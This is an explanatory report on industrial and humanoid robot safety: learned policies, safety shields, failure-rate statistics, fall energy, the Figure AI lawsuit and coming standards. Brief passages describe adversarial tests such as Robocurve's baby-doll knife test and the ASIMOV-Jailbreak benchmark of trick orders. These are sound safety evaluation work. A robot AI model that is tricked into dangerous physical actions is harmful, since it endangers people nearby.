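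The guarantee holds only while the error stays within 1 cm. The error at the elbow may differ from the error measured at the end of the arm, and if the robot's body sways, the whole arm sways with it. The guarantee also applies only to the scene that the camera recorded. During a one-second reach, a person can walk 1.6 m into a path that was clear when the software certified it. The method can therefore stop an arm from knocking over a shelf, but it doesn't replace a shield that tracks people. The shield *X-Safe* (June 2026) also covers only surroundings that hardly move, and it gives a probability of avoiding collisions instead of a certainty.

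Long and colleagues tested their method on a Unitree G1, apparently the same model as the humanoid that hit the boy in Shaanxi. The robot picked up an object from a cluttered table, pressed a lift button and harvested a berry from among branches, all without a collision. The researchers ran each task only once, which they name as a main limitation. With three successes in three attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The trials show that the method can run on a real robot, but the case for its safety depends on the proof and on how well the 1 cm bound holds.

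## Robots driven by learned policies

The proof behind SARA shield holds for any policy, however bad, so it doesn't help estimate how often a learned policy proposes a dangerous movement. That rate matters when a robot runs without such a shield or when one of the shield's assumptions fails.

### From an image to a movement

The most general learned policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Google DeepMind's version, which can control two-armed robots and whole humanoids. At the assembly bench, such a model would work roughly like this:

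1. The worker says, "Pass me the next bracket."
2. Cameras photograph the tray and the bench. Software converts the images and the words into long lists of numbers and feeds them to the neural network, usually together with the arm's joint angles.
3. The network outputs a short series of movements, such as small changes to the joint angles.
4. An ordinary controller turns the first few of these into motor commands.
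5. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Software trains the network by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs resemble example movements, so nobody writes rules for recognising a bracket or approaching a hand. People often record the examples by steering a robot remotely. Parada reports that a smaller version of the model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

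A second model plans longer jobs. The one described in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) divides a job into steps, passes each step to the vision-language-action model and follows the video to determine when the step is finished. In tests where it had to find the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its average error was 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels almost half a metre in that time.

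The models may also run far from the robot. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, the successor released in November 2026 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay. For every tenth of a second of delay, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels another 5 cm based on an old image.

### Why the errors are hard to bound

Engineers can calculate an upper limit on the positioning error of a calibrated arm because they know the causes, such as bending links and expanding metal, and can measure how much error each one adds. Nobody has a similar list of causes for a neural network's errors. The network may respond differently to two images that look the same to a person, and there are too many possible images to test them all.

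The errors are also systematic. *X-Safe*, from a Berkeley team, describes a policy trained on 100 demonstrations of an arm putting an object into a bin. When a cylinder was placed in the arm's usual path, the arm hit it in all 25 runs, sometimes lightly and sometimes hard enough to knock it over, but still completed the task in 52 percent of them. The demonstrations had contained no obstacle, so the policy had not learned to avoid one.

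Safety is harder to ensure during contact. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, explain that the equations of motion change abruptly when a gripper touches something, sticks to it or starts to slide. A mathematical guarantee that holds for one of these situations often fails in the next. Position and force are also closely linked during contact, so a position error that hardly matters in free space can hurt someone. If a stiffly controlled arm aims 2 mm too far into a clamped hand, ISO's stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre gives a force of 150 newtons, which is above the sustained limit.

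Zhang and colleagues add that recordings of failures and near misses during contact are scarce. Most training data show robots doing things right.

### Three million hours without a failure

Without a known limit on the errors, the remaining option is to count them. Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then:

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

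To be 95 percent confident that a robot's true failure rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free trial of length T, long enough that a robot failing at rate λ would have only a 5 percent chance of finishing it without a failure. This gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. For one failure per million hours, the upper limit of performance level d, T is about 3 million hours, or 342 years for one robot running day and night.

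A single failure during the trial makes it longer:

| Dangerous failures during the trial | Hours needed | Years for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 342 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 542 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 719 |

Even a robot that meets the requirement would often fail the trial. A robot that averaged one failure in 2 million hours, twice as good as required, would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million hours without one. A robot ten times better than required would have a 74 percent chance.

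Each new version would also need its own trial. Google announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) followed 103 days later, on 10 November. To collect 3 million hours in that time, Google would have needed more than 1,200 robots running around the clock.

Current success rates show roughly how far learned policies are from the required reliability. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid with the new model moved metal brackets from bins to trays with 96 percent success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). At one bracket per minute, the other 4 percent would be 2.4 failures an hour. Most of those are probably harmless, such as a dropped bracket. But for the model to reach level d without other safeguards, at most one in 2.4 million failures could be dangerous. Kanishka Rao, a director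 at DeepMind, told reporters that even closing the remaining 4 percent gap would be difficult.

### What simulation, fleets and adversarial tests add

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once and put a person's hand in the way every time, so it can cover situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Google used a language model to turn one real scene into thousands of simulated ones, and Infobae reports that it also helped the developers find out why tasks failed.

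A failure rate measured in a simulator is only as accurate as the simulator's physics. When researchers in Glasgow moved a policy from a simulator to a real arm, the gripper's height was off by 4.2 cm on average, and only half of its movements ended within 1 cm of the target. They attribute this partly to differences in joint friction, delays and contact. Even a hundred million simulated hours would not correct such errors, because every hour would use the same wrong friction.

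Robot fleets collect data under real friction and around real people. A thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year would collect 3 million hours in 18 months. However, an hour in which nobody comes near the robot provides almost no evidence about injuries. People would also have to work beside these robots before anyone had shown that they were safe. A safety shield offers a way around this. If the shield records every movement it blocks, engineers can measure, without anyone getting hurt, how often the policy proposes something dangerous.

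Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for failures. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put a simulated person into models of six robot cells, each with a planted safety flaw. The person could combine six ways of walking with six ways of bending, in sequences of eight actions. Each search could try at most 320 of the roughly 2.8 trillion possible sequences. An algorithm rewarded the simulated person for getting into danger, so the person learned to reach around a barrier or through a feed opening. The algorithm missed the flaw once in 60 searches, while choosing movements at random missed it seven times.

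Huck and colleagues say their method can't replace a thorough hazard analysis. The method also assumes that the robot always reacts the same way to the same human action. Many learned policies choose their movements partly at random, so one harmless run doesn't show that the next will be harmless.

Other testers attack the policy directly. Robocurve placed a baby doll next to a baguette and told a robot holding a knife to stab the object that was not the bread. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27 percent of Robocurve's tests, and in 88 percent when the researchers blurred the camera images. *LEASH* (2026) is a broader collection, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot.

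The testers chose the hardest cases they could think of, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. One failure disproves a claim that a robot never does something, but passing many tests can't establish how rare the remaining failures are.

### Taking a screw from someone's palm

Training can also make a policy gentler. In the Glasgow study, *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) taught a UR3e arm to take small objects, such as screws, from a person's open hand. The gripper can hardly avoid touching the palm, so the team aimed to keep the contact force below 50 newtons, which is stricter than ISO's limit of 140 newtons for sustained contact with a hand.

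Their policy is much simpler than a vision-language-action model. It receives nine numbers (the positions of the gripper and the hand, and the gripper's velocity) and outputs a small movement. It learned by trial and error in a simulator, where it earned points for four things:

- getting closer to the hand, with a bonus of 500 points for reaching the object
- touching gently, worth 50 points minus the force in newtons, so that a 10-newton contact earned 40 points and an 80-newton contact cost 30
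- moving smoothly
- taking large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it

The team then trained versions with different weights and ran each through 1,000 simulated attempts.

| What the training rewarded | Attempts above 50 N |
|---|---|
| Reaching the object only | 52% |
| Reaching and gentle contact | 13% |
| All four, with gentle contact counting double | 0.2% |

The final version of ContactRL succeeded in 87 percent of attempts. Another training method, SAC-Lagrangian, matched its violation rate but succeeded in only 56 percent, so ContactRL's main advantage over it was a higher success rate.

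The points discourage hard contact without forbidding it. With the final weights, reaching the object with a force of 250 newtons would still earn 100 points, more than never reaching it. Mulkana and colleagues write that the policy alone cannot guarantee safety, so they added a shield on the real arm. Every 4 milliseconds, a filter smooths the commanded speed, and the shield scales it down if the kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 joules. They assume a mass of 0.93 kg, so the speed limit is about 0.8 metres per second.

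Twelve volunteers then held out five kinds of object in two positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The force stayed below 10 newtons in all of them, below 7 in 95 percent, and below 3 in most. Cylinders and screws caused higher forces than cubes.

All 360 handovers used both the trained policy and the shield, so the experiment can't separate their effects directly. With ISO's stiffness for a hand, the collision formula gives a peak force of about 130 newtons when a 0.93 kg gripper hits a free hand at the shield's speed limit. To stay below 10 newtons, the gripper would have to be moving at about 6 cm per second, less than a tenth of the permitted speed. The energy limit therefore probably had little to do with the low forces. The slow approach the policy had learned explains them better, though the filter and the volunteers, whom the team had told to be cautious, may also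 have helped. Some volunteers moved their hands slightly to complete the handover.

The same calculation gives reason to doubt that the shield guarantees forces below 50 newtons. The 0.30-joule limit would keep the force on a free hand below that level only if the palm were about as soft as ISO assumes the abdomen to be. The assumed mass of 0.93 kg is also low, since the gripper alone weighs about that much. If the arm's effective mass were 4 kg, its kinetic energy at the speed limit would be 1.3 joules.

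The sensor could also have missed very short force peaks, because it took a reading every 4 milliseconds, a quarter of the rate in ISO's procedure. The force readings don't show pressure, which also depends on contact area. Ten newtons through the tip of a screw with an area of 5 square millimetres is 200 newtons per square centimetre, which is above ISO's sustained limit for some parts of the hand. Mulkana and colleagues name contact area as a subject for future work. The 360 handovers without a violation show only that the true violation rate is probably below about one in 120.

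### Masking unsafe movements

ContactRL's shield limits how hard the gripper can hit anything. X-Safe instead is designed to keep the arm from touching anything except the object it is meant to grasp. It works with different arms and policies, as long as the software has a simulated copy of the arm and its surroundings.

1. The software draws 1,024 random poses close to the current one and checks in the simulated copy which of them would collide.
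2. If too many do, it cuts away the part of the region where the collisions are and draws again, up to 12 times.
3. Once few enough of the poses collide, the software shrinks the policy's movement to fit the remaining region. If that region reaches only 40 percent as far as the largest permitted step in that direction, the arm makes 40 percent of the movement.
4. If the region never passes the check, the arm moves towards the region's centre, away from the obstacles.

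This shrinking, called action masking, makes the arm slow down as it approaches an obstacle. A simpler shield would let the arm reach the edge of the safe region and stop it there, repeatedly leaving it in awkward poses next to the obstacle.

The guarantee concerns the region. With 99.5 percent confidence, no more than 2 percent of it should consist of colliding poses. The number of samples needed for this is:

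M ≥ 2 × ln(1/δ) / (ε × τ²)

Here δ is the permitted chance of being wrong (0.005), ε is the colliding share (0.02), and τ is a setting of the statistical test (0.5). The formula gives about 2,100 samples, but X-Safe draws 1,024. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual for such bounds, that many samples give a confidence closer to 92 percent.

Even the intended guarantee is fairly weak. If 2 percent of the poses in a region collide, the chance of collision is 2 percent only if the arm picks a pose from the region at random, which a policy reaching for a can between other objects does not do. A 2 percent chance at every step would mean about 20 collisions in a typical task of 1,000 steps, though the measured results were much better.

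| Test | Safeguard | Task success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Franka arm, cluttered bin | None | 73% | 31% of time steps |
| | RAIL, an earlier method | 53% | 0.8% of time steps |
| | X-Safe | 66% | 0.04% of time steps |
| Real xArm7 with an obstacle | None | 52% | All 25 runs |
| | X-Safe | 44% | None of 25 runs |

On the real arm, the 8-point drop in success amounts to two runs out of 25, so it could easily be chance. The slowdown is clearer, since successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. Most of the remaining failures happened because the policy kept steering towards the obstacle and the fallback kept moving the arm away until time ran out. Stopping the arm instead would have been worse, since in simulation it cut the success rate from 66 to 44 percent because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

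X-Safe's developers assume the surroundings hardly move and leave people to future work. The software checks poses against where objects are now, whereas SARA shield allows for where they could be a moment later. X-Safe also treats every touch as a collision, so it would prevent the handover that ContactRL was built for.

### Semantic safety

A robot can keep its forces within every limit and still do something dangerous because it misinterprets the situation. If it hands a worker a knife blade-first, the contact may be too gentle to register on a force gauge. That is a failure of semantic safety, which depends on what objects and instructions mean. Contact safety depends on how hard, how fast and with what shape the robot touches someone. A robot that offers the handle but crushes the worker's fingers against the bench fails only on contact safety.

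*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes semantic safety as the countless common-sense rules of places where people live and work. Google tests it with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. The second version is based on real injury reports and includes questions such as which injury is most likely in a given situation. A version from July 2026 tests whether a planning model refuses to start an unsafe movement and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

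The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, measures whether someone can trick a robot into a dangerous action with a cleverly worded order. Google published the benchmark in November 2026, and news reports give two sets of scores, which may come from different ways of scoring the same test.

| Report | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 99.5% | 82% |
| UA.News, citing Ars Technica | 98.8% | 73.5% |

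In the newest system, the language model Gemini 4 Argon supervises the robot's decisions. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the model from July. By either count, the share of tricks that succeeded fell by a factor of more than 20. If the 98.8 percent applies to all 1,500 orders in the benchmark, about 18 still worked.

These scores measure decisions about orders, so a robot with a perfect score could still press too hard on a person. Google also tested movement near people. Infobae reports that safe task completion rose by 43 percent when people were close and by 33 percent near obstacles. It gives no starting rates, so the 43 percent rise could be from 20 percent to 29, or from 60 to 86.

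Independent benchmarks now assess safety separately from task completion. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) records what the robot does during existing tests and checks the recording against eight groups of safety rules. An arm that puts the cup on the shelf but breaks a rule on the way counts as an unsafe success. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers 13 categories of physical, instruction and perception safety and finds that unsafe successes remain common.

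A robot holding a sharp object needs both semantic and contact safety. SARA shield lets an arm approach a clamped hand about five times as fast with a blunt housing as with a pointed corner. A person or another system must therefore identify what the arm is holding before the shield can apply the right speed limit.

### Should the safety layer use AI?

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes the position stated in its title. On this view, a separate layer that uses no machine learning should be able to stop the robot, whatever the AI does.

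The best argument for a separate safety layer is that engineers can test it. A light curtain has a few parts with known failure rates, and it works the same way after the policy is updated, while the policy itself would need 3 million hours of trials after every update. In the model card for its smaller robot model, Google DeepMind (2026) also recommends separate controllers for collision-free movement, balance and force, plus safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Its newer models can stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

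Nvidia, which makes the chips that many of these robots run on, wants the two sides more closely connected. Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it keep working when they are safe. Amit Goel, a senior director at Nvidia, said that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". Samuel Reeves, who runs the safety company Fort Robotics, wants robots to receive information about a person's position and pose that is reliable enough for safety decisions.

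Their strongest argument is that a simple safety layer has to assume the worst about everything it can't recognise. In a comparison by Thumm and colleagues, the arm kept 7 percent of its normal progress with a fixed stop zone and 93 percent with SARA shield. A layer that can't tell a foam block from a steel edge must apply the steel edge's limit to both. Cutting the power to a humanoid isn't safe, so something has to choose a better response.

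The evidence for this side is weaker. The 93 percent came from laboratory tracking, and the shield itself does not learn. Nvidia's argument in Mint is about design and gives no failure rate for the system. *LEASH* and the ASIMOV scores show that AI can refuse many dangerous orders, but none of them approaches one failure in a million hours. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Google's paper on the second ASIMOV benchmark, presents the reliability grades of ISO 13849-1 as achievable for AI systems once developers close several gaps, including a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

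The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a separate safety layer may also need perception. SARA shield depends on a system that locates people, and in a crowded factory that system may well use a neural network. Such a detector is hard to safety-rate, whether it is part of the learned policy or the separate layer.

As with AI person detectors, it matters more whether the AI can only make the robot more cautious or can also relax a limit. Nvidia's system would do both, and its extra productivity would come from deciding when the robot may keep working. Hansen and Xu describe the same pair of decisions in Google's planning model, which halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. The restart is the decision that would need a certified check, because a mistaken one could put a moving robot next to someone, while an unnecessary halt only loses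 a few seconds.

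## Humanoid robots, which cannot safely be switched off

Stopping a humanoid when a person comes near is harder than stopping a robot arm. In most industrial arms, springs press the brakes shut and an electric current holds them open, so the arm stops and holds its position when the current is cut. Designers build the rest of the safety system around this, so that a broken cable or failed sensor cuts the power.

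A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power, its joints go slack and it falls. Mint quotes Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, who warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine: cut the power at once, brake and then cut the power, or brake and keep the power on. A robot arm bolted in place can use any of them, but a standing humanoid can safely use only the third unless it first sits or lies down. The parts that keep it upright must therefore keep working during the emergency.

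### The energy of a fall

A falling robot's energy is its mass times gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged model, the 4NE1, that weighs 80 kg. If the centre of mass of such a robot is 0.9 m above the floor when it stands and 0.1 m when it lies flat, the energy is:

E = m × g × h = 80 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 630 joules

The Munich team used ISO's pain data to derive energy limits of 0.49 joules for a blunt blow to the hand and 1.6 joules for one to the chest. A full fall involves almost 400 times as much energy as the chest limit allows. A robot falling the same distance could weigh only about 200 grams and stay within that limit. Even a 35 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops half a metre gains about 170 joules.

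The robot doesn't have to fall far to become dangerous. The table treats it as a stiff pole that tips over its feet.

| Tilt from upright | Energy of an 80 kg robot |
|---|---|
| 4° | 1.7 J |
| 10° | 11 J |
| 20° | 43 J |
| 45° | 207 J |
| Flat on the floor | 630 J |

When a falling 1.8 m robot has tipped 4 degrees, its top has moved only 13 cm, but its energy already exceeds the chest limit. At 20 degrees, it would hit the chest of someone standing about 45 cm in front of it at roughly 1.3 metres per second, with an effective mass of about 50 kg. The collision formula gives a peak force of almost 1,000 newtons, but ISO allows only 280. The model is crude at such high forces, and a real humanoid would probably buckle at the knees, but correcting for both would still leave the force above the limit.

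A person can also end up underneath the robot. It weighs about 785 newtons, and ISO's limit for sustained force on the chest is 140 newtons, so a fifth of the robot's weight is enough to exceed it. Without power, the robot can't get up. Releasing the brakes on a robot arm can free someone it has trapped, but releasing a humanoid's joints only makes it limp, so someone has to lift it off.

Padding helps when a robot's arm hits someone, but a falling robot has far too much energy for padding to absorb. Even an ideal cushion that pushed back with a constant 280 newtons would need to be more than 2 metres thick to absorb 630 joules, and a 5-centimetre one would absorb only 14 joules.

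A stiff 1.8 m pole that starts from a lean of 2 degrees takes about 1.6 seconds to reach the floor. An alert adult facing a falling robot can often step aside in that time, but someone kneeling with their back to it probably can't.

A falling humanoid needs a separation distance of about 4.4 m, compared with about 1.05 m for the arm in the earlier example. The robot reaches about 1.8 m as it falls, and a person who keeps walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.6 m before it lands. The distance is greater if the robot stumbles forwards first.

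### How rarely balance may fail

If a fall can injure someone, keeping the robot upright is a safety function, and designers have to add up the failure rates of every part that function depends on. Suppose each leg has six motorised joints, and each joint fails dangerously once in a million hours. Together, the twelve joints would have a dangerous failure about once in 83,000 hours, which meets only performance level a. A fleet of 1,000 humanoids that each worked 2,000 hours a year would have about 24 such failures a year.

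To meet level d, the usual requirement for an industrial arm's protective stop, each joint would have to fail less than once in 12 million hours. Joints failing at that rate would use up the robot's entire allowed failure rate, leaving none for the battery, the computer or the tilt sensor. A second motor in every joint would help, but it would also make the robot heavier, so it would fall with more energy.

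A failed joint does not always make the robot fall, and a fall can hit someone only if they are within reach. If a person is within reach 1 percent of the time, the rate of dangerous falls is 100 times lower than if someone were always there. A barrier greatly reduces the risk by keeping people out of reach.

A humanoid can also fall because its software misjudges a step, even when all its hardware is working. If a learned policy controls its balance, the rate of such falls is as hard to establish as any other failure rate of a learned policy.

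### What the makers do about it

Neura's founder, David Reger, told Mint that the 4NE1 tries to recover its balance when it detects a problem, such as a knee that stops responding. If it can't, it collapses straight down onto itself.

Like an imploding building, a robot that folds up over its own feet releases as much energy as one that topples, but it endangers a much smaller area. If the working joints also slow the descent to half a metre per second, the robot has only about 10 joules of kinetic energy on the way down, compared with 630 at the end of a free fall. Ten joules is still above the chest limit, and a person's foot under the robot would bear much of its weight, but the hazard is far smaller.

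In Reger's example, only one joint fails, and the others still have power. If the battery fails completely, the robot needs another way to slow its fall, such as joints that resist movement even without electricity.

Other makers avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts its robots on wheeled bases with the battery and electronics at the bottom. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall". This is believable on a flat floor, where a robot with a base 60 cm wide and its centre of mass 30 cm up would have to tilt 45 degrees to tip over. A humanoid with feet 25 cm long and its centre of mass 90 cm up would tip over at about 8 degrees. A kerb, a ramp or a heavy box at the end of a long arm would reduce the wheeled robot's margin.

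A wheeled robot can still hurt someone it runs into. Brad Porter, the head of Cobot, which makes wheeled robots with arms, argues that its machines move at walking speed, lack a crushing grip and don't need to put much energy into the space around them. But an 80 kg robot moving at 1.4 metres per second has 78 joules of kinetic energy, and under ISO's formula it could hit the chest of a person who isn't pinned in place at only about 0.34 metres per second. The advantage of a stable base is that the robot can brake and cut its power before it reaches anyone.

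Limiting joint force and speed is a natural precaution for a humanoid's arms, but in the legs it conflicts with balance. A robot that stumbles has to swing a leg forward quickly to catch itself, and that leg can hit someone. A controller that kept the leg within the contact limits might prevent the kick but cause a fall. A strict limit on the arms could also prevent a movement the robot uses to steady itself.

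Agility, a company in Oregon, keeps its robots inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. The cage is the most convincing measure for normal production, because nobody is inside for a robot to fall on. It doesn't protect a technician who goes in for maintenance. The standard precaution is to lock out the power, but that makes a standing humanoid fall, so someone first has to bring the robot to the floor or hang it from a frame.

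Noble Machines, a Californian company, is developing a two-legged robot for construction sites, factories and mines. Its co-founder Wei Ding argues that sending a robot to work near toxic chemicals or heavy machinery keeps people out of danger. This argument is fair where the robot replaces the only person who would have been there, but weaker on a building site full of other workers.

Makers told the reporter they knew of no one a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. The accidents in China described earlier involved kicks and blows, not falls. The case for treating falls as a major hazard therefore comes more from physics than from accident records, which are short because few humanoids have worked near people so far.

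### The dispute over Figure's robots

A humanoid can also injure someone without losing its balance. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoids for factories and homes, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His complaint includes allegations about how hard one of its models can hit. Figure denies the allegations.

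Gruendel had worked on safety at Amazon and formally joined Figure in October 2024. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, which quotes the complaint at length, reports that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment. He alleges that the only other person responsible for worker safety was a contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing.

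The complaint mostly concerns the Figure 02, the company's model at the time. In July 2025 Gruendel ran impact tests. He alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", which he calculated to be more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

The force meant by "twenty times" depends on which pain threshold he used. Twenty times ISO's limit for the face is 1,300 newtons, and twenty times its sustained limit for the hand is 2,800. Either would break a jaw, which fails at about 660 newtons in DLR's analysis. Almost any strong arm can hit this hard if nothing limits its speed. By the collision formula, a fist with an effective mass of 4 kg reaches 1,300 newtons against a clamped face at about 2.4 metres per second, and DLR's light arm moved faster than that in some of its tests.

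It therefore matters more whether Figure's robots had a reliable limit on speed or force, and a reliable way to keep people at a distance. Without such a limit, an impact test should use the robot's top speed, even if the robot normally moves gently.

Most of Gruendel's other allegations concern these missing protections. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post that draws on the filing, lists several:

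- Employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency-stop controls.
- A malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator and left a gash about 6 mm deep, narrowly missing an employee.
- A robot came within 60 cm of kicking a person in the head.
- Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.

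An emergency stop button that cuts power to a humanoid robot stops its arm from hitting someone, but may also make the robot fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A certificate for the button would show that it works reliably, but not whether cutting the power is safe.

Press accounts disagree about when Gruendel warned the company's leaders. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* dates the warning about skull fractures to September, while Gizmodo places his message to the chief executive, Brett Adcock, soon after the July tests. The earlier date fits better because Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, the day after a public holiday.

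Gruendel alleges that Figure attributed his dismissal to a change in business direction, five weeks after a positive review and a raise. A Figure spokesperson later said that the company had dismissed him for poor performance. Landes's *The Steel-Door Warning* prints the full statement, which calls the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". The discrepancy may help Gruendel, although a company can have more than one reason for a dismissal. Figure could point to a June 2025 post in which he praised the company's "safety-forward approach", though that post was about the robot's battery.

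A verdict might not settle how dangerous the robot is. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that all three claims rest on California law, although the case is in federal court. One provision protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, so Gruendel could win without proving that the robot can fracture a skull. Another presumes retaliation if an employee is dismissed within 90 days of complaining about working conditions, and the employer then has to rebut that presumption. Figure could also win by showing that it had good reason to dismiss him, whatever the force measurements were.

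By early December 2026, no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure had meanwhile moved on to the Figure 03, a new model with soft materials on its body. Adcock says the company has more than a thousand robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. He hopes a Figure robot will be able to do hours of chores in any home by about May 2027, but says sales to consumers would have to wait until the robots had proved safe and reliable. In tests that Figure reported in September 2026, its robots completed 237 of 420 household tasks in homes they had not trained in.

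### The standard that ISO is writing

An outside body can check a humanoid's emergency stop or motor controller against existing standards for control systems. It can't yet certify the whole robot's balance against a dedicated ISO safety standard, because none is finished. Existing standards don't fill this gap, according to BSI, the British standards body. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that come from moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, which covers robots outside industry, doesn't apply in factories.

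ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. The scope of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". This can include four-legged robots and robots that balance on two wheels, but should exclude robots like Dexmate's, which stand on their base without active balancing.

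Novanta, whose staff take part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. ISO opened the committee consultation on the initial draft in 2026. A wider vote among its members and a final approval come next, and ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. Germany plans to adopt it as a European standard, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

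Several kinds of humanoid will remain outside its scope. It excludes places with free public access, so it would not have covered the dancing robot in the Shaanxi shopping mall. It excludes homes, where Figure wants to place its robots. It leaves out the hazards of working underground or in corrosive or explosive surroundings, which include some of the places Noble Machines has in mind. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, although a humanoid steered by remote control falls just as hard as any other.

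The standard also covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 for whole applications, the same division as in ISO 10218. Until Part 2 appears, a factory that buys a humanoid in 2028 will have to work out for itself how far away people must stay and what the robot may carry near them.

The working group has to decide what counts as a safe stop. Standing still under power is quick, but everything that keeps the robot upright must keep working. Crouching ends in a stable position, but takes a second or two, and a bending knee could trap a hand in that time. Folding up on the spot is a last resort. A robot will probably need all of these and a rule for choosing between them. Making that choice will then be a safety function too.

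The group also has to decide how reliable a humanoid's balance must be. If it required performance level d, as ISO does for an arm's protective stop, few designs with a single motor in each joint would probably pass. If it accepted a lower level, it would have to compensate by keeping people farther away. At 4.4 m, a humanoid could not hand parts to anyone. Allowing people closer would require a test showing that a failing robot folds up in place from every posture, including while holding a heavy box out in front.

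### What the US safety institute wants to know

The United States is at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, asked the public which research on humanoids should come first. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice contains eight questions and proposes no new rules. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

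NIOSH asks which tasks humanoids could do, how their risks and benefits compare with those of other robots, which hazards matter most and which safety controls should get priority. It also asks how humanoids affect workers' trust and workload. Trust matters because a worker who has watched a humanoid stay upright for months sees little reason to keep 4 metres away in case it falls.

Another question is what tests or measures would show how safe these robots are under realistic working conditions. In a crash test like DLR's, testers could cut the power of an 80 kg humanoid beside a standing dummy, then a kneeling one, and measure the force on the dummy's head and chest. This would show how badly a fall can hurt someone and whether a controlled collapse works, but not how often the robot falls in ordinary use. For that, NIOSH would need fall records from factories that already use humanoids,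 including the falls that hit nobody.

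## European law on machines whose safety depends on learning

NIOSH can study how safe humanoids are, but it can't keep one off the market. In Europe, manufacturers have to establish that a machine is safe before they sell it. From 20 January 2027 they will do so under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive that didn't mention machine learning.

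Unlike ISO 10218, the Regulation protects consumers as well as workers, so it would cover a chess robot at a tournament in an EU country. It may not cover a household robot, because it excludes domestic appliances that certain other European laws cover. At trade fairs and similar events, companies may demonstrate a machine that doesn't comply if they post a notice of this and take adequate measures to protect people.

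### From risk assessment to CE mark

Every machine has to meet the essential health and safety requirements in the Regulation's Annex III. These describe aims and mostly leave figures such as force limits to standards. A manufacturer must remove hazards if possible, protect people from those that remain, and only then rely on warnings. If current technology can't achieve one of the aims, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

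The integrator counts as the cell's manufacturer, and so does a factory that builds a cell for its own use. Either of them has to:

1. assess the risks, including foreseeable misuse
2. design the cell to reduce those risks
3. write technical documentation and keep it for at least 10 years
4. assess the cell's conformity with the requirements, or have an outside body do it
5. sign the declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

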